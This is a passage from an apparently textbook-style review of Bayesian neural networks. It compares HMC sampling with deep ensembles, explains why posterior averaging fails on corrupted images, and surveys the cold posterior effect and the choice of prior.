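The main network was a 20-layer residual network, a standard design for image recognition, and the data were 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. Izmailov and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with a layer that normalises each image separately, because batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, which makes the likelihood hard to interpret. They also replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function, because HMC follows the slope of the posterior and works better when that slope changes smoothly.

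For each new sample, HMC puts its particle, the current weight setting, through three moves:

1. Draw a random momentum for every weight.
2. Follow the particle through many tiny steps, each of which needs the gradient over the whole training set.
3. Accept the end point or stay at the old one, with a probability that corrects for the error of using finite steps.

The distance to travel is derived from the case of a Gaussian with standard deviation s, where the particle swings back and forth with period 2πs. After a quarter of a period, πs/2, its position depends only on the random momentum and not on where it started, so the end point is an independent draw. With a prior variance of 0.2, the distance is 0.70, which takes 70,248 steps per sample at a step size of 0.00001. At fifty times that step size, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 12.5%, and without the correction in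 move 3 the test negative log-likelihood rose from 0.33 to 0.90.

Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. This took 61 million passes through the data, about 2,400 times as many as the 25,000 used to train a deep ensemble of 50 networks. An ordinary network took 500 passes. Each HMC sample took roughly an hour.

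No diagnostic can prove that a chain has found all the posterior. The usual check, R̂, compares the variance of a quantity across all chains with its variance inside each one, and a value near 1 means the chains agree. On CIFAR-10, R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were exploring different regions of weight space while making similar predictions. Since users need the predictions, the samples are a good reference.

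### How close the ensemble comes

Two measures compare each method's predictions with HMC's. Agreement is the share of test images on which both give the highest probability to the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, averaged over images. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 differ from 0.8 and 0.2 by 0.1. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, which gives the best score one could reasonably expect from a method that uses less computation.

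| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |

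The ensemble closes about four fifths of the accuracy gap between one network and HMC, and about two thirds of the gap in total variation. It is nearer to HMC than variational inference is, even though variational inference is designed to fit the posterior. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, the noisy training rule of the previous section run on small batches, does about as well as the ensemble. HMC also had the best test log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of film reviews, but the ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated. Every method except the single network was somewhat underconfident.

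Izmailov and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the trained networks did best with a penalty corresponding to a prior variance of 0.1, half the variance used for HMC. The trained networks are therefore not modes of the posterior that HMC sampled. The study also left out data augmentation, which ordinary image training relies on, so 83.4% is lower than such a network normally reaches.

The posterior was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. With confidence as the score, HMC reached an AUROC of 0.857 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.853 on both for the ensemble. Two methods built for detection did as well or better on CIFAR-100 (0.858 and 0.882) and far better on house numbers (0.967 and 0.991).

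HMC's good performance comes entirely from averaging. A single HMC sample classifies worse than a trained network because its training loss is higher than the minimum that gradient descent finds. On some test images, the predicted probability of the correct label ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across samples. The average prediction over hundreds of samples is accurate and not overconfident, as long as the samples make different errors.

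### The reversal on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues then tested the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with artificial noise, blur and other damage at five intensities. This is a covariate shift, because the inputs change but the correct labels do not. Researchers often cite robustness to such shifts as a reason to use Bayesian methods. Averaged over all corruptions, HMC scored 70.9%, about the same as a single trained network at 71.0%. The ensemble scored 77.0% and Langevin dynamics 78.8%. At high intensities, the single network was more accurate than HMC's average of 720 samples.

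The most striking case is pixelation. At the strongest setting, the sampled posterior scored 44% and the MAP network 69%, although the posterior scored more than five points higher on clean images. A person could still easily recognise the pixelated objects.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain the reversal using networks small enough for repeated HMC runs. Their weight decay coefficient of 100, on a summed loss, matches the Gaussian prior's variance of 1/100, so HMC and weight-decayed training are compared under the same prior. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for a network with two hidden layers.

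| | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Stripe | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% | 77.6% |
| Variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% | 70.5% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 69.5% |

The posterior loses the most on noise and brightness. With a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, it did relatively well when the digits were rotated, shifted, scaled or sheared. But it scored nearly 20 points below MAP on photographs of house numbers, which contain the same ten digits. When CIFAR-10 classifiers were tested on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, the posterior beat the MAP network, though not an ensemble of ten.

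### Weights that the data never touch

The explanation starts with the blank corners of the digit images, which Pearce and colleagues used as a case against weight-decayed ensembles. In the previous section's linear example, a weight whose input was always 0 had a posterior equal to its prior. Lemma 1 of the paper extends this to neural networks. A first-layer weight on a blank pixel does not affect the likelihood, so if its prior is independent of the prior on the other weights, the posterior is the product of that weight's prior and a factor for the other weights. The weight's MAP value is the peak of its prior, which is 0 for a zero-mean Gaussian.

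Ordinary training ends close to that peak because weight decay keeps shrinking the idle weight. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, about 2% of the weight's starting value is left after 78,200 steps (200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128), so a weight that started at 0.05 ends at about 0.001. In each posterior sample, the idle weight is instead a new draw from the prior, whose standard deviation in the MNIST experiments was 0.1, a hundred times the trained weight's final value. Longer training shrinks the trained weight further, but the spread of the posterior draws stays the same however long sampling runs.

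This difference has no effect until the corner pixels are nonzero. Suppose 60 of them receive noise with a standard deviation of 3, one of the paper's test conditions. The noise shifts a hidden unit's total input by a random amount, whose standard deviation is 3 × 0.001 × √60, or 0.02, for the trained network and 2.3 for a posterior sample.

A ReLU unit passes the positive values of these random shifts and blocks the negative ones, so they do not cancel in the average as they would in a linear model, where an unfamiliar input only widens the error bar. If a unit's total should be 0 but the shifts spread it as a Gaussian around 0 with standard deviation 2.3, the unit outputs 0.4 × 2.3, about 0.9, on average. Assuming a fixed bound on the other weights, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that as the pixel grows brighter, the label that a typical posterior sample predicts comes to depend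 only on that sample's random weights and no longer on the rest of the image.

Blank pixels are a special case of linear dependence. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training. The data then constrain the sum w₁ + w₂ but not the difference w₁ − w₂, which keeps its prior distribution. If a test image has x₁ = 1 + d and x₂ = 1 − d, the unit receives (w₁ + w₂) + d(w₁ − w₂). The MAP solution sets the two weights equal, so d has no effect, whereas a posterior sample adds a random multiple of d. The same holds for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary.

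Directions with very little variation behave almost the same way. In a linear model with noise variance 1 and prior variance 0.01, the prior contributes a precision of 100. If 60,000 images vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, the data add a precision of 60,000 × 0.0001 = 6. The posterior variance along that direction is then 100/106, or 94%, of the prior variance.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues confirmed the prediction by ranking directions in the MNIST image data by variance. Along the low-variance directions, the first-layer weights in HMC samples followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 lowest-variance directions badly hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP network. The two performed about equally well when the noise was along the 50 highest-variance directions.

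A convolutional network applies the same weights to every part of the image, so a blank corner is harmless. The dependencies that matter are between pixels within the small patches that a filter covers, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Noise destroys these dependencies, while shifting the whole image preserves them, which fits the pattern of failures. The authors tested this mechanism on their small networks and expect it to hold for the larger network that produced the pixelation result.

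Very small training sets cause the same problem, because a few images leave many directions without variation. With 50 training digits, MAP scored 66.4% and HMC 53.4%, but with 1,000 both scored about 90%.

Deep ensembles avoid this problem because they average MAP solutions. Variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight mostly avoids it too, because it cannot represent a distribution that is wide only along a diagonal direction such as w₁ − w₂. It is still vulnerable to blank pixels, where the training data leave a single weight unconstrained. Some of the robustness that people credit to approximate Bayesian methods may therefore come from the approximation.

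Weight decay also matters less than the lemma suggests. Networks trained without any decay were still competitive on most corruptions, because their weights started small and the idle ones did not change. Larger starting weights made the networks less robust. Small idle weights protect a trained network, and they can come from either weight decay or small initial weights.

In the linear analysis of ensembles, weight-decayed members wrongly lacked the prior variance of idle weights. This variance helps flag unfamiliar images but makes it harder to identify the object in a noisy image. The posterior follows correctly from its prior in both cases, but the prior is implausible because it gives a corner pixel as much influence as a central one before training on any labels.

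### A prior built from the inputs

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues therefore changed the prior on the first layer. They compute the covariance matrix Σ of the training inputs, after shifting each input feature to have mean zero, and set

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, the prior is wide. Along a direction in which they do not vary, its variance is only ε. In the example with two equal inputs, the difference w₁ − w₂ now stays near zero in every posterior sample, as it does in the MAP solution. The prior depends on the training images but not on their labels, so it does not count the evidence in the labels twice.

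For a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. For the fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the prior made the posterior competitive with an ensemble of ten across most corruptions. However, the posterior still trailed a single MAP network when the contrast of CIFAR-10 images was changed.

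The first prior did little to help the convolutional MNIST network with brightness and fog. Both corruptions add roughly the same amount c to every pixel, so a filter's output changes by c times the sum of its weights. A second prior that pulls this sum towards zero repaired most of the damage from these corruptions, but it did not help with Gaussian noise. Each prior thus fixes the kind of shift it was designed for.

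The covariance prior does not help with every distribution shift. In one MNIST variant, ten pixels reveal the label in every training image but not at test time. Those pixels vary a lot in training, so the covariance prior favours large weights on them. With the fully connected network, it scored 87.0%, below the plain Gaussian prior's 90.8% and the MAP network's 88.7%. With the convolutional network, the posteriors under both priors scored about 64%, compared with 48.6% for a single MAP network and 73.0% for the ensemble.

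### What extra width does to the posterior

Idle directions also occur beyond the first layer. Kobialka and colleagues studied how their number grows when a network has more units than it needs, using up to 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 separate chains. Sampling on that scale was possible because the networks were tiny, with four hidden layers of 16 units.

The two-weight network from earlier sections, whose weights multiply to give a slope, shows the effect once it has M hidden units. The slope is then the sum of M products, one for each unit. If the data fix the slope at β, the two weights in each unit have a covariance of β/M, and the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance as M grows. For β = 1 and a prior variance of 1, the covariance is 0.01 with 100 units. Plotted one or two at a time, the weights look like draws from the prior, even though the data fix the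 slope exactly.

Kobialka and colleagues call this prior conformity. They explain it in deeper networks with the Laplace approximation, which keeps the prior variance in every direction that the data do not constrain. Their samples show the same pattern in the middle layers, but weights in the first and last layers, which handle the inputs and outputs, have narrower or multi-peaked distributions.

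The posterior samples reflected the data even though each weight, viewed alone, looked like a draw from the prior. The samples contained intricate correlations between weights, and the networks predicted well. Variational inference with independent Gaussians discards those correlations, and researchers have found that the data can have no effect on wide networks trained this way.

Width also makes sampling easier. With few units, a chain can get stuck where every ReLU unit is switched off and the gradient vanishes. For a positive input and weights that are symmetric around zero, all M units are off with probability 2⁻ᴹ, which is one in four with two units and one in 65,536 with 16. The chains also stayed in separate peaks of the posterior in small networks, but these peaks merged into a smoother distribution as width increased. Test likelihood improved only slowly between 10 to 20 chains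 and 10,000.

As in the corner-pixel example, the data leave many directions in a wide network's weight space unconstrained. An accurate sampler fills all of them with prior noise, whereas weight decay removes most of this noise from a trained network. The noise has no effect on familiar inputs, by construction, but it can change predictions on unfamiliar ones.

### Faster samplers against ensembles

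Samplers have become much faster since 2021, mainly because they start each chain at a trained network instead of a random point, run many short chains in parallel, and skip the accept-or-reject move. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) combines all three changes, running a chain from each member of a deep ensemble. In this type of sampler, the particle moves at constant speed and the gradient changes only its direction. According to *Position*, sampling used to take 10 or 100 times longer than the initial training and now takes about as long.

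That sampler still needs the gradient over the full training set at every step. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) prove that small-batch noise of equal strength in all directions does no harm in the limit of small steps, because it only randomises the direction of travel. Real batch noise is much stronger for some weights than for others, which distorts the samples. On a ten-dimensional test distribution, correlated noise raised their measure of squared bias from 0.003 to 0.50. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise, much as Adam does, reduced it to 0.055. The full-gradient sampler had a bias of 0.0001, so the corrected version is scalable but no longer exact.

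The table compares deep ensembles with samplers of this generation by test negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Regression scores can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. The first five rows are from Kobialka and colleagues, who used ten members per ensemble and ten chains per sampler. The last two are from Sommer and colleagues, as collected in *Position*.

| Task | Weights | Deep ensemble | Sampling |
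|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | about 700 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Bicycle rentals | about 700 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Concrete strength | about 700 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Building energy use | about 700 | −1.56 | −1.95 |
| CIFAR-10, small residual network | 76,106 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, larger residual network | 11.2 million | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Imagenette photographs, transformer | 22 million | 0.99 | 0.77 |

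Sampling is ahead in every row. The four regression ensembles were trained with AdamW and early stopping, so they are weight-decayed but not strictly MAP estimates. Only the concrete and energy results are clearly larger than the variation between the three random splits of the data. On the image tasks, sampling mainly improved the predicted probabilities, while accuracy hardly changed: 82.2% against 82.7% for the small network, 90% against 91% for the larger one, and 77% for both methods with the transformer.

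Each chain takes more computation than an ensemble member, so Kobialka and colleagues also compared the two methods using equal computation. On the airfoil data, 125 ensemble members scored −0.03, while ten chains scored −0.77 and had half the prediction error. In a radar signal classification task, a single chain had a negative log-likelihood of 0.15, against 0.29 for an ensemble of 8,000. The chain's accuracy was also higher, 94.4% against 91.5%, but that is a difference of two examples in a test set of 71.

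*Position* also reports gains for networks with 73 million weights and for a language model in which the sampler covered 218 million of 8 billion weights. Neither comparison includes an ensemble. The sampled language model recognised unfamiliar text better than the ordinarily trained one, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.80, but was slightly worse at predicting English.

There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. Sommer and Rügamer, who wrote *Position*, also worked on the other two studies in the table, and they concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for networks of this size. The chains also inherit the equal weighting of the ensembles they start from, since a short chain explores only the area near its starting point. These methods add to an ensemble the spread of plausible weights around each member. The comparisons suggest that this local spread helps more than adding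 members, at least on small networks.

*Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (Liang, Lukens and colleagues, 2025), a study by a different group, directly compared ensembles with a long HMC run. The training set was 1,200 images of the digits 0 to 7, and the unfamiliar inputs included the digits 8 and 9 and images of pure noise. The last two columns give average epistemic uncertainty, using the entropy measure from the first section. Every method except the long HMC run took about the same wall-clock time.

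| | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Epistemic, wrong answers | Epistemic, unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MAP network | 92.3% | 0.253 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 92.4% | 0.246 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Ensemble of 80 | 92.5% | 0.239 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| Short HMC, full posterior | 78.4% | 1.273 | 0.325 | 0.598 |
| Short HMC, anchored at MAP | 93.0% | 0.233 | 0.265 | 0.459 |
| Long HMC | 93.6% | 0.222 | 0.410 | 0.713 |

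The ensemble's accuracy is within about a point of the long run's, but its epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs is only a sixth as large, and using eight times as many members barely changes that. The linear analysis predicts this underestimate when all members shrink their idle weights. Sampling the full posterior on a short budget gives plenty of uncertainty but 14 points less accuracy.

Liang and colleagues combine the two methods by sampling from the posterior under a narrower prior, which is centred on the MAP network and has a tenth of the original variance. The procedure uses the training data twice, to find the centre and in the likelihood, so it does not sample from the original posterior. It still recovers most of the accuracy and more than half of the uncertainty of the long run.

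They also tested whether the extra uncertainty is useful. They trained a small second network to predict, from each method's uncertainty scores, whether the classifier would be wrong on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The anchored sampler had nearly four times as much epistemic uncertainty as the ensemble on unfamiliar inputs, but this raised the second network's AUROC only from 0.855 to 0.885.

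## Experiments that change the prior or the posterior temperature

Liang and colleagues got better predictions from a short sampling run by narrowing the prior around a trained network. A cruder way to narrow a posterior is to raise it to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

A posterior temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower T gives a sharper, "cold" one. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the peak, which is the MAP estimate, so lowering T from 1 towards 0 goes from full Bayesian averaging to a single network trained with weight decay. If the prior and the likelihood are both right, no temperature has a better expected score than T = 1, so a gain from cooling means that something in the model or the computation is wrong.

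In the linear example, the posterior variance was 1/4 for the weight with data and 1 for the weight without. At T = 0.1 these variances fall to 0.025 and 0.1, and the mean does not change. Some papers instead apply the power 1/T to the likelihood alone, which is called tempering. At T = 0.1 this counts every example ten times, so the variance of the weight with data falls to 1/31 and its mean rises from 75% to 97% of the maximum-likelihood value. The weight without data keeps its prior variance of 1.

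### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on film reviews. Every weight had a standard normal prior, and the sampler used small batches, momentum and added noise. At temperature T = 1, the average of 27 sampled image classifiers did worse than one network trained with stochastic gradient descent, which reached 92.2% accuracy. Accuracy and negative log-likelihood improved a lot below T = 0.1, and the averaged networks still did better than the single one at T = 0.0001. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved the Brier score and the calibration error.

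The image baseline used an L2 coefficient of 0.002, which for 50,000 images corresponds to a prior variance of about 0.01, a hundredth of the sampler's. The film-review baseline had the same prior as the sampler, but it overfitted after about ten passes through the data. Wenzel and colleagues reported its results from the epoch that did best on the test set, a choice that favours the baseline.

Researchers had been cooling posteriors for years. Wenzel and colleagues list two papers that did so by mistake, one that sampled at T = 1/√n because of an implementation error and another whose original code cooled the posterior. Papers on variational inference commonly multiplied the penalty for diverging from the prior by a factor between 0.5 and 0.00001, which amounts to tempering. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

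### Is the sampler at fault?

A sampler that draws from the wrong distribution could make a good posterior look bad. Wenzel and colleagues checked theirs by measuring the average squared momentum of the weights, whose distribution is known exactly when the simulation is accurate. Of 132 groups of weights, 2 fell outside the 99% range, about as many as chance would produce. Without their two refinements, a rescaling of each layer and a step size that repeatedly falls towards zero, 51 groups fell outside it.

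They also generated 100 labelled examples from a small random network drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. Their sampler and HMC both did best at T = 1. On the real image data, the best temperature was below 1 for all batch sizes from 32 to 256. Extrapolating to infinitely many samples improved the score at T = 1, but not enough to match the cold posteriors.

### Is the Gaussian prior at fault?

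Wenzel and colleagues drew random networks from a standard normal prior and ran them on the CIFAR-10 training images. Each network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing the labels. Scaling the prior to the number of inputs of each unit, as practitioners do when initializing weights, gave similar results.

Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect. For variances from 0.001 to 10, the best temperature was always far below 1, and at 0.001 the network did badly at every temperature. Larger networks needed lower temperatures, which is consistent with a bad prior whose influence grows with the number of weights. Any prior matters more when there is less training data, but experiments with smaller training sets gave mixed evidence. As the training set shrank, the image classifier's posterior at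 T = 1 got worse gradually and had lower cross-entropy than the MAP network, while the film-review model's posterior got worse faster than its MAP network.

### Is data augmentation at fault?

Data augmentation makes it unclear how many data points to count, so Wenzel and colleagues repeated the image experiment without augmentation or batch normalisation. Accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, and cross-entropy was 0.393 and 0.392 respectively. They called this result slightly inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues took it as evidence that T = 1 is close to optimal. They then reran the original code and found that the cold posterior effect disappeared when they turned off augmentation alone. Batch normalisation made little difference.

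Data augmentation cannot explain the benefit of cooling on the film reviews, which were not augmented. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC at several temperatures on these reviews with the same architecture, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, ahead of both a single network and an ensemble. Cooling slightly improved only the calibration error. They used a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, so the two studies differ in both the prior and the sampler, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

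Miscounting is probably not the whole story for images either. Nabarro and colleagues gave augmentation a valid likelihood and still found that cooling helped.

### Are the labels too clean?

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the cold posterior effect to the likelihood, but for a different reason. The makers of image benchmarks keep only photographs with clear labels. Suppose three annotators label each photograph independently, and the makers keep it only if all three agree. If each annotator says "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, all three say "cat" with probability 0.73, all three say "dog" with probability 0.001, and they disagree with probability 0.27. The log-likelihood of the label "cat" is 3 log 0.9, three times the usual value, which is the same as tempering the likelihood at T = 1/3.

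Aitchison's account answers Wenzel and colleagues' objection to Wilson and Izmailov's argument that a cold posterior is just the ordinary posterior under a modified likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues pointed out that probabilities raised to the power 1/T no longer sum to 1. One can add an extra label to absorb the remainder, but they considered it un-Bayesian to give probability to a label that can never occur. In Aitchison's account, the extra label does occur, because it stands for the photographs that the curators threw away.

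Noci and co-authors tested in 2021 whether label curation explains the cold posterior effect. They could produce the effect by curating labels artificially, but found none on a real curated dataset. The clean-likelihood results also count against curation as the explanation, because the effect nearly vanishes on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, even though the dataset is just as curated. Noci and co-authors also produced the effect separately with augmentation and with bad priors, so a single cause is unlikely.

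Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling also made HMC's predictions much more robust to noisy test images, a weakness of HMC described in the previous section. This benefit does not depend on any of the explanations above. Raising the prior to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T, so the random weights on blank pixels shrink. In the example with 60 noisy corner pixels, T = 0.01 would reduce the random shift in a hidden unit's input from 2.3 to 0.23.

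### Prior scales and families under accurate sampling

Izmailov and colleagues varied the variance of the Gaussian prior on CIFAR-10 and on film reviews, using one short HMC chain of 40 samples for each value. Too small a variance hurt performance much more than too large a one, but every variance they tried gave better results than the single trained network. Their explanation is that a wide prior already favours networks that make very confident predictions, so widening it further changes little.

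For film reviews, they then kept the prior's variance near 1/40 and changed its shape. They tried a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a mixture of two Gaussians with variances 1/40 and 1/160.

| Prior | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.317 | 0.025 |
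| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.304 | 0.024 |

The logistic prior scores slightly better on all three measures, but each row comes from a single chain of 80 samples. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture has more influence than the distribution over weights on which functions a network favours.

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for better priors by examining the weights of networks trained without any prior. In a fully connected network, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and resembled a Laplace distribution, whose log density falls in proportion to the size of the weight. In convolutional networks, the weights within one 3 × 3 filter were strongly correlated. Based on these observations, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues proposed three alternatives to the independent Gaussian: a Laplace prior, a Student-t prior with three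 degrees of freedom, and a Gaussian prior in which the correlation between two weights of a filter is e^(−d), where d is their distance in pixels. Neighbouring weights then have a correlation of 0.37 and opposite corners 0.06.

The tests took about 10,000 GPU hours. For each combination of prior, temperature and network, five sampling chains made 2,700 passes through the data and kept 250 samples each. The results depended on the architecture:

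- In fully connected networks on handwritten digits and clothing, the heavy-tailed priors lowered the test error and the negative log-likelihood at T = 1, and the cold posterior effect disappeared or reversed.
- In small convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors generally did worse than Gaussian ones, even though the trained weights had heavy tails. The correlated prior helped a little.
- In residual networks on CIFAR-10, the correlated prior helped mostly at low temperatures, so it made the cold posterior effect larger.

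The fully connected results are the best evidence that a poor prior can cause the effect, and the convolutional results show the risk of choosing a prior from a histogram of trained weights. Changes in calibration and in the detection of unfamiliar images did not match changes in accuracy. On clothing images, for example, the heavy-tailed priors improved calibration but worsened detection. Plain gradient descent often matched the sampled networks on test error, but almost all of the sampled networks beat it on likelihood, calibration and detection.

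On nine regression datasets, T = 1 was best everywhere and no prior won overall. The Student-t prior had the lowest median squared error on four datasets, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. Four of the nine show the range:

| Median squared error | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.802 | 0.963 | 0.729 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 1.520 | 0.977 | 0.958 |
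| Power plant output | 0.287 | 0.156 | 0.149 |
| Protein structure | 1.297 | 1.151 | 1.259 |

Some of these gaps look large, but R̂, which should be near 1, was between 1.5 and 2.5 on these tasks. The chains had not converged, so the gaps may reflect the sampler more than the prior.

### Seven practical methods and four priors

Few practitioners have enough compute for such sampling. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested whether the prior matters for methods that practitioners can run. They crossed four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy) with seven inference methods and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. They used small convolutional networks for images of handwritten digits and clothing, and an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. They left out data augmentation because of its effect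 on temperature. The baseline was a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay.

The seven methods fall into three groups:

- Two forms of variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Bayes by Backprop trains the means and variances by ordinary gradient steps, and IVON uses an update that resembles Adam.
- The Laplace approximation, with a separate curvature estimate for each weight and a linearised network for predictions.
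- Four ensembles whose members repel each other. Two use the rule of D'Angelo and Fortuin, and two use Stein variational gradient descent, which also averages the training gradient over nearby members. In each pair, one version repels weights and the other repels outputs.

For every combination of method, prior, dataset and temperature, Cheng and colleagues searched 8 to 18 settings of the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size, chose the one with the best validation accuracy, and ran it with three random seeds. Within each method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped at every temperature, although the priors' tails differ greatly. The curves for the other measures also largely overlapped, with slightly more separation in a few cases.

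The choice of method mattered much more. Variational inference improved a lot with cooling but was the weakest method even at its best temperature. The Laplace approximation had good negative log-likelihoods but poor calibration. The repulsive ensembles often matched or beat the weight-decayed network. Temperature affected them only slightly, though somewhat more when the repulsion acted on outputs.

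Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with a repulsive ensemble at a low temperature, and tuning the temperature before the prior. At temperature T, the rule of D'Angelo and Fortuin moves each member in a direction proportional to

∇log p(w | D) − T ∇log ρ(w)

where ρ is again the density of the members. At T = 10⁻⁷ the repulsion has practically vanished, and with a Gaussian prior what remains is an ordinary ensemble trained with an L2 penalty. The finding that low temperatures did as well as T = 1, or slightly better, is therefore indirect support for the weight-decayed ensemble. It is only indirect because a plain ensemble was not among the seven methods. The baseline was also a single network, so some of the ensembles' advantage comes simply from averaging.

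The study also gave each prior only one fixed scale, so it compares the shapes of priors and cannot show the effect of tuning their widths. Settings were selected for accuracy, but the most accurate settings do not always give the best uncertainty estimates, and Cheng and colleagues blame this selection for a spike in the Laplace approximation's likelihood curves. The tuning budget was small, and the networks were modest by current standards. The result does not contradict the sampling experiments of Fortuin and colleagues, who found in a side experiment that variational inference hardly responded to the prior. A crude approximation of the posterior may lose the differences that a better prior makes.

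In *The fine print on tempered posteriors*, Pitas and Arbel (2023) found that the coldest posterior under the Laplace approximation, which is the trained network itself, often gave the best accuracy. They also found that gains in calibration came with a loss of accuracy.

### Why cooling helps variational inference

Textbooks describe variational inference with independent Gaussians as overconfident, which makes it odd that sharpening the result should help. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, resolve this for linear regression. The method is overconfident about the weights and about unfamiliar inputs, but underconfident on average about inputs like the training data. The argument is short:

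1. Let Σ be the exact posterior covariance of d weights. The best independent Gaussian has the correct mean, and its variance for weight i is 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. Collect these variances in a diagonal matrix S.
2. It follows that trace(Σ⁻¹S) = d, which is also trace(Σ⁻¹Σ).
3. With noise variance σ² and prior variance s², Σ⁻¹ = XᵀX/σ² + I/s², where the rows of X are the training inputs. Substituting this into step 2 gives trace[XᵀX(S − Σ)]/σ² = trace(Σ − S)/s².
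4. The right side is never negative, because the independent Gaussian never overstates the variance of a single weight. The left side is proportional to the average excess of its predictive variance over the exact one, taken over the training inputs.

The variance that the approximation loses in idle directions thus reappears as excess variance on familiar inputs. Suppose that the features of each training input are all equal, the prior and noise variances are both 1, and the squared lengths of the training inputs sum to 100. The table gives the variance of the prediction for a familiar input of length 1 and for an unfamiliar one at right angles to the data. Cooling multiplies the variational variance by T and doesn't change the mean, so the last column gives the temperature at which that variance would be exact.

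| | Exact variance | Variational variance | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, familiar | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 0.50 |
| 2 features, unfamiliar | 1 | 0.0196 | 51 |
| 1,024 features, familiar | 0.0099 | 0.91 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 features, unfamiliar | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The prior variance was 1, so with 1,024 features variational inference has learned almost nothing about how uncertain it should be. Odgers and colleagues prove that its predictive variance returns to the prior's as the number of features grows. The result requires inputs whose length stays fixed as features are added, a condition they omit when stating it. In their experiment with 1,024 features, the MAP estimate, which has no such uncertainty, scored far better on familiar inputs than variational inference at T = 1.

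The prior and the likelihood are correct in this example, so the gain from cooling comes entirely from the approximation. Accurate samplers do not make this approximation error, so it cannot explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues. No single temperature suits all inputs. On standard regression datasets with 500 fixed nonlinear features, Odgers and colleagues found that the temperature whose predictions best matched the exact ones was below 1 for familiar inputs and often above 1 for unfamiliar ones, under each of the several distance measures they used.

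Their evidence for neural networks is weaker because it comes from only one example. They trained two networks to fit a sine curve, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider error bars on the training data than the one with 16, which fits the theory.

### Priors over functions

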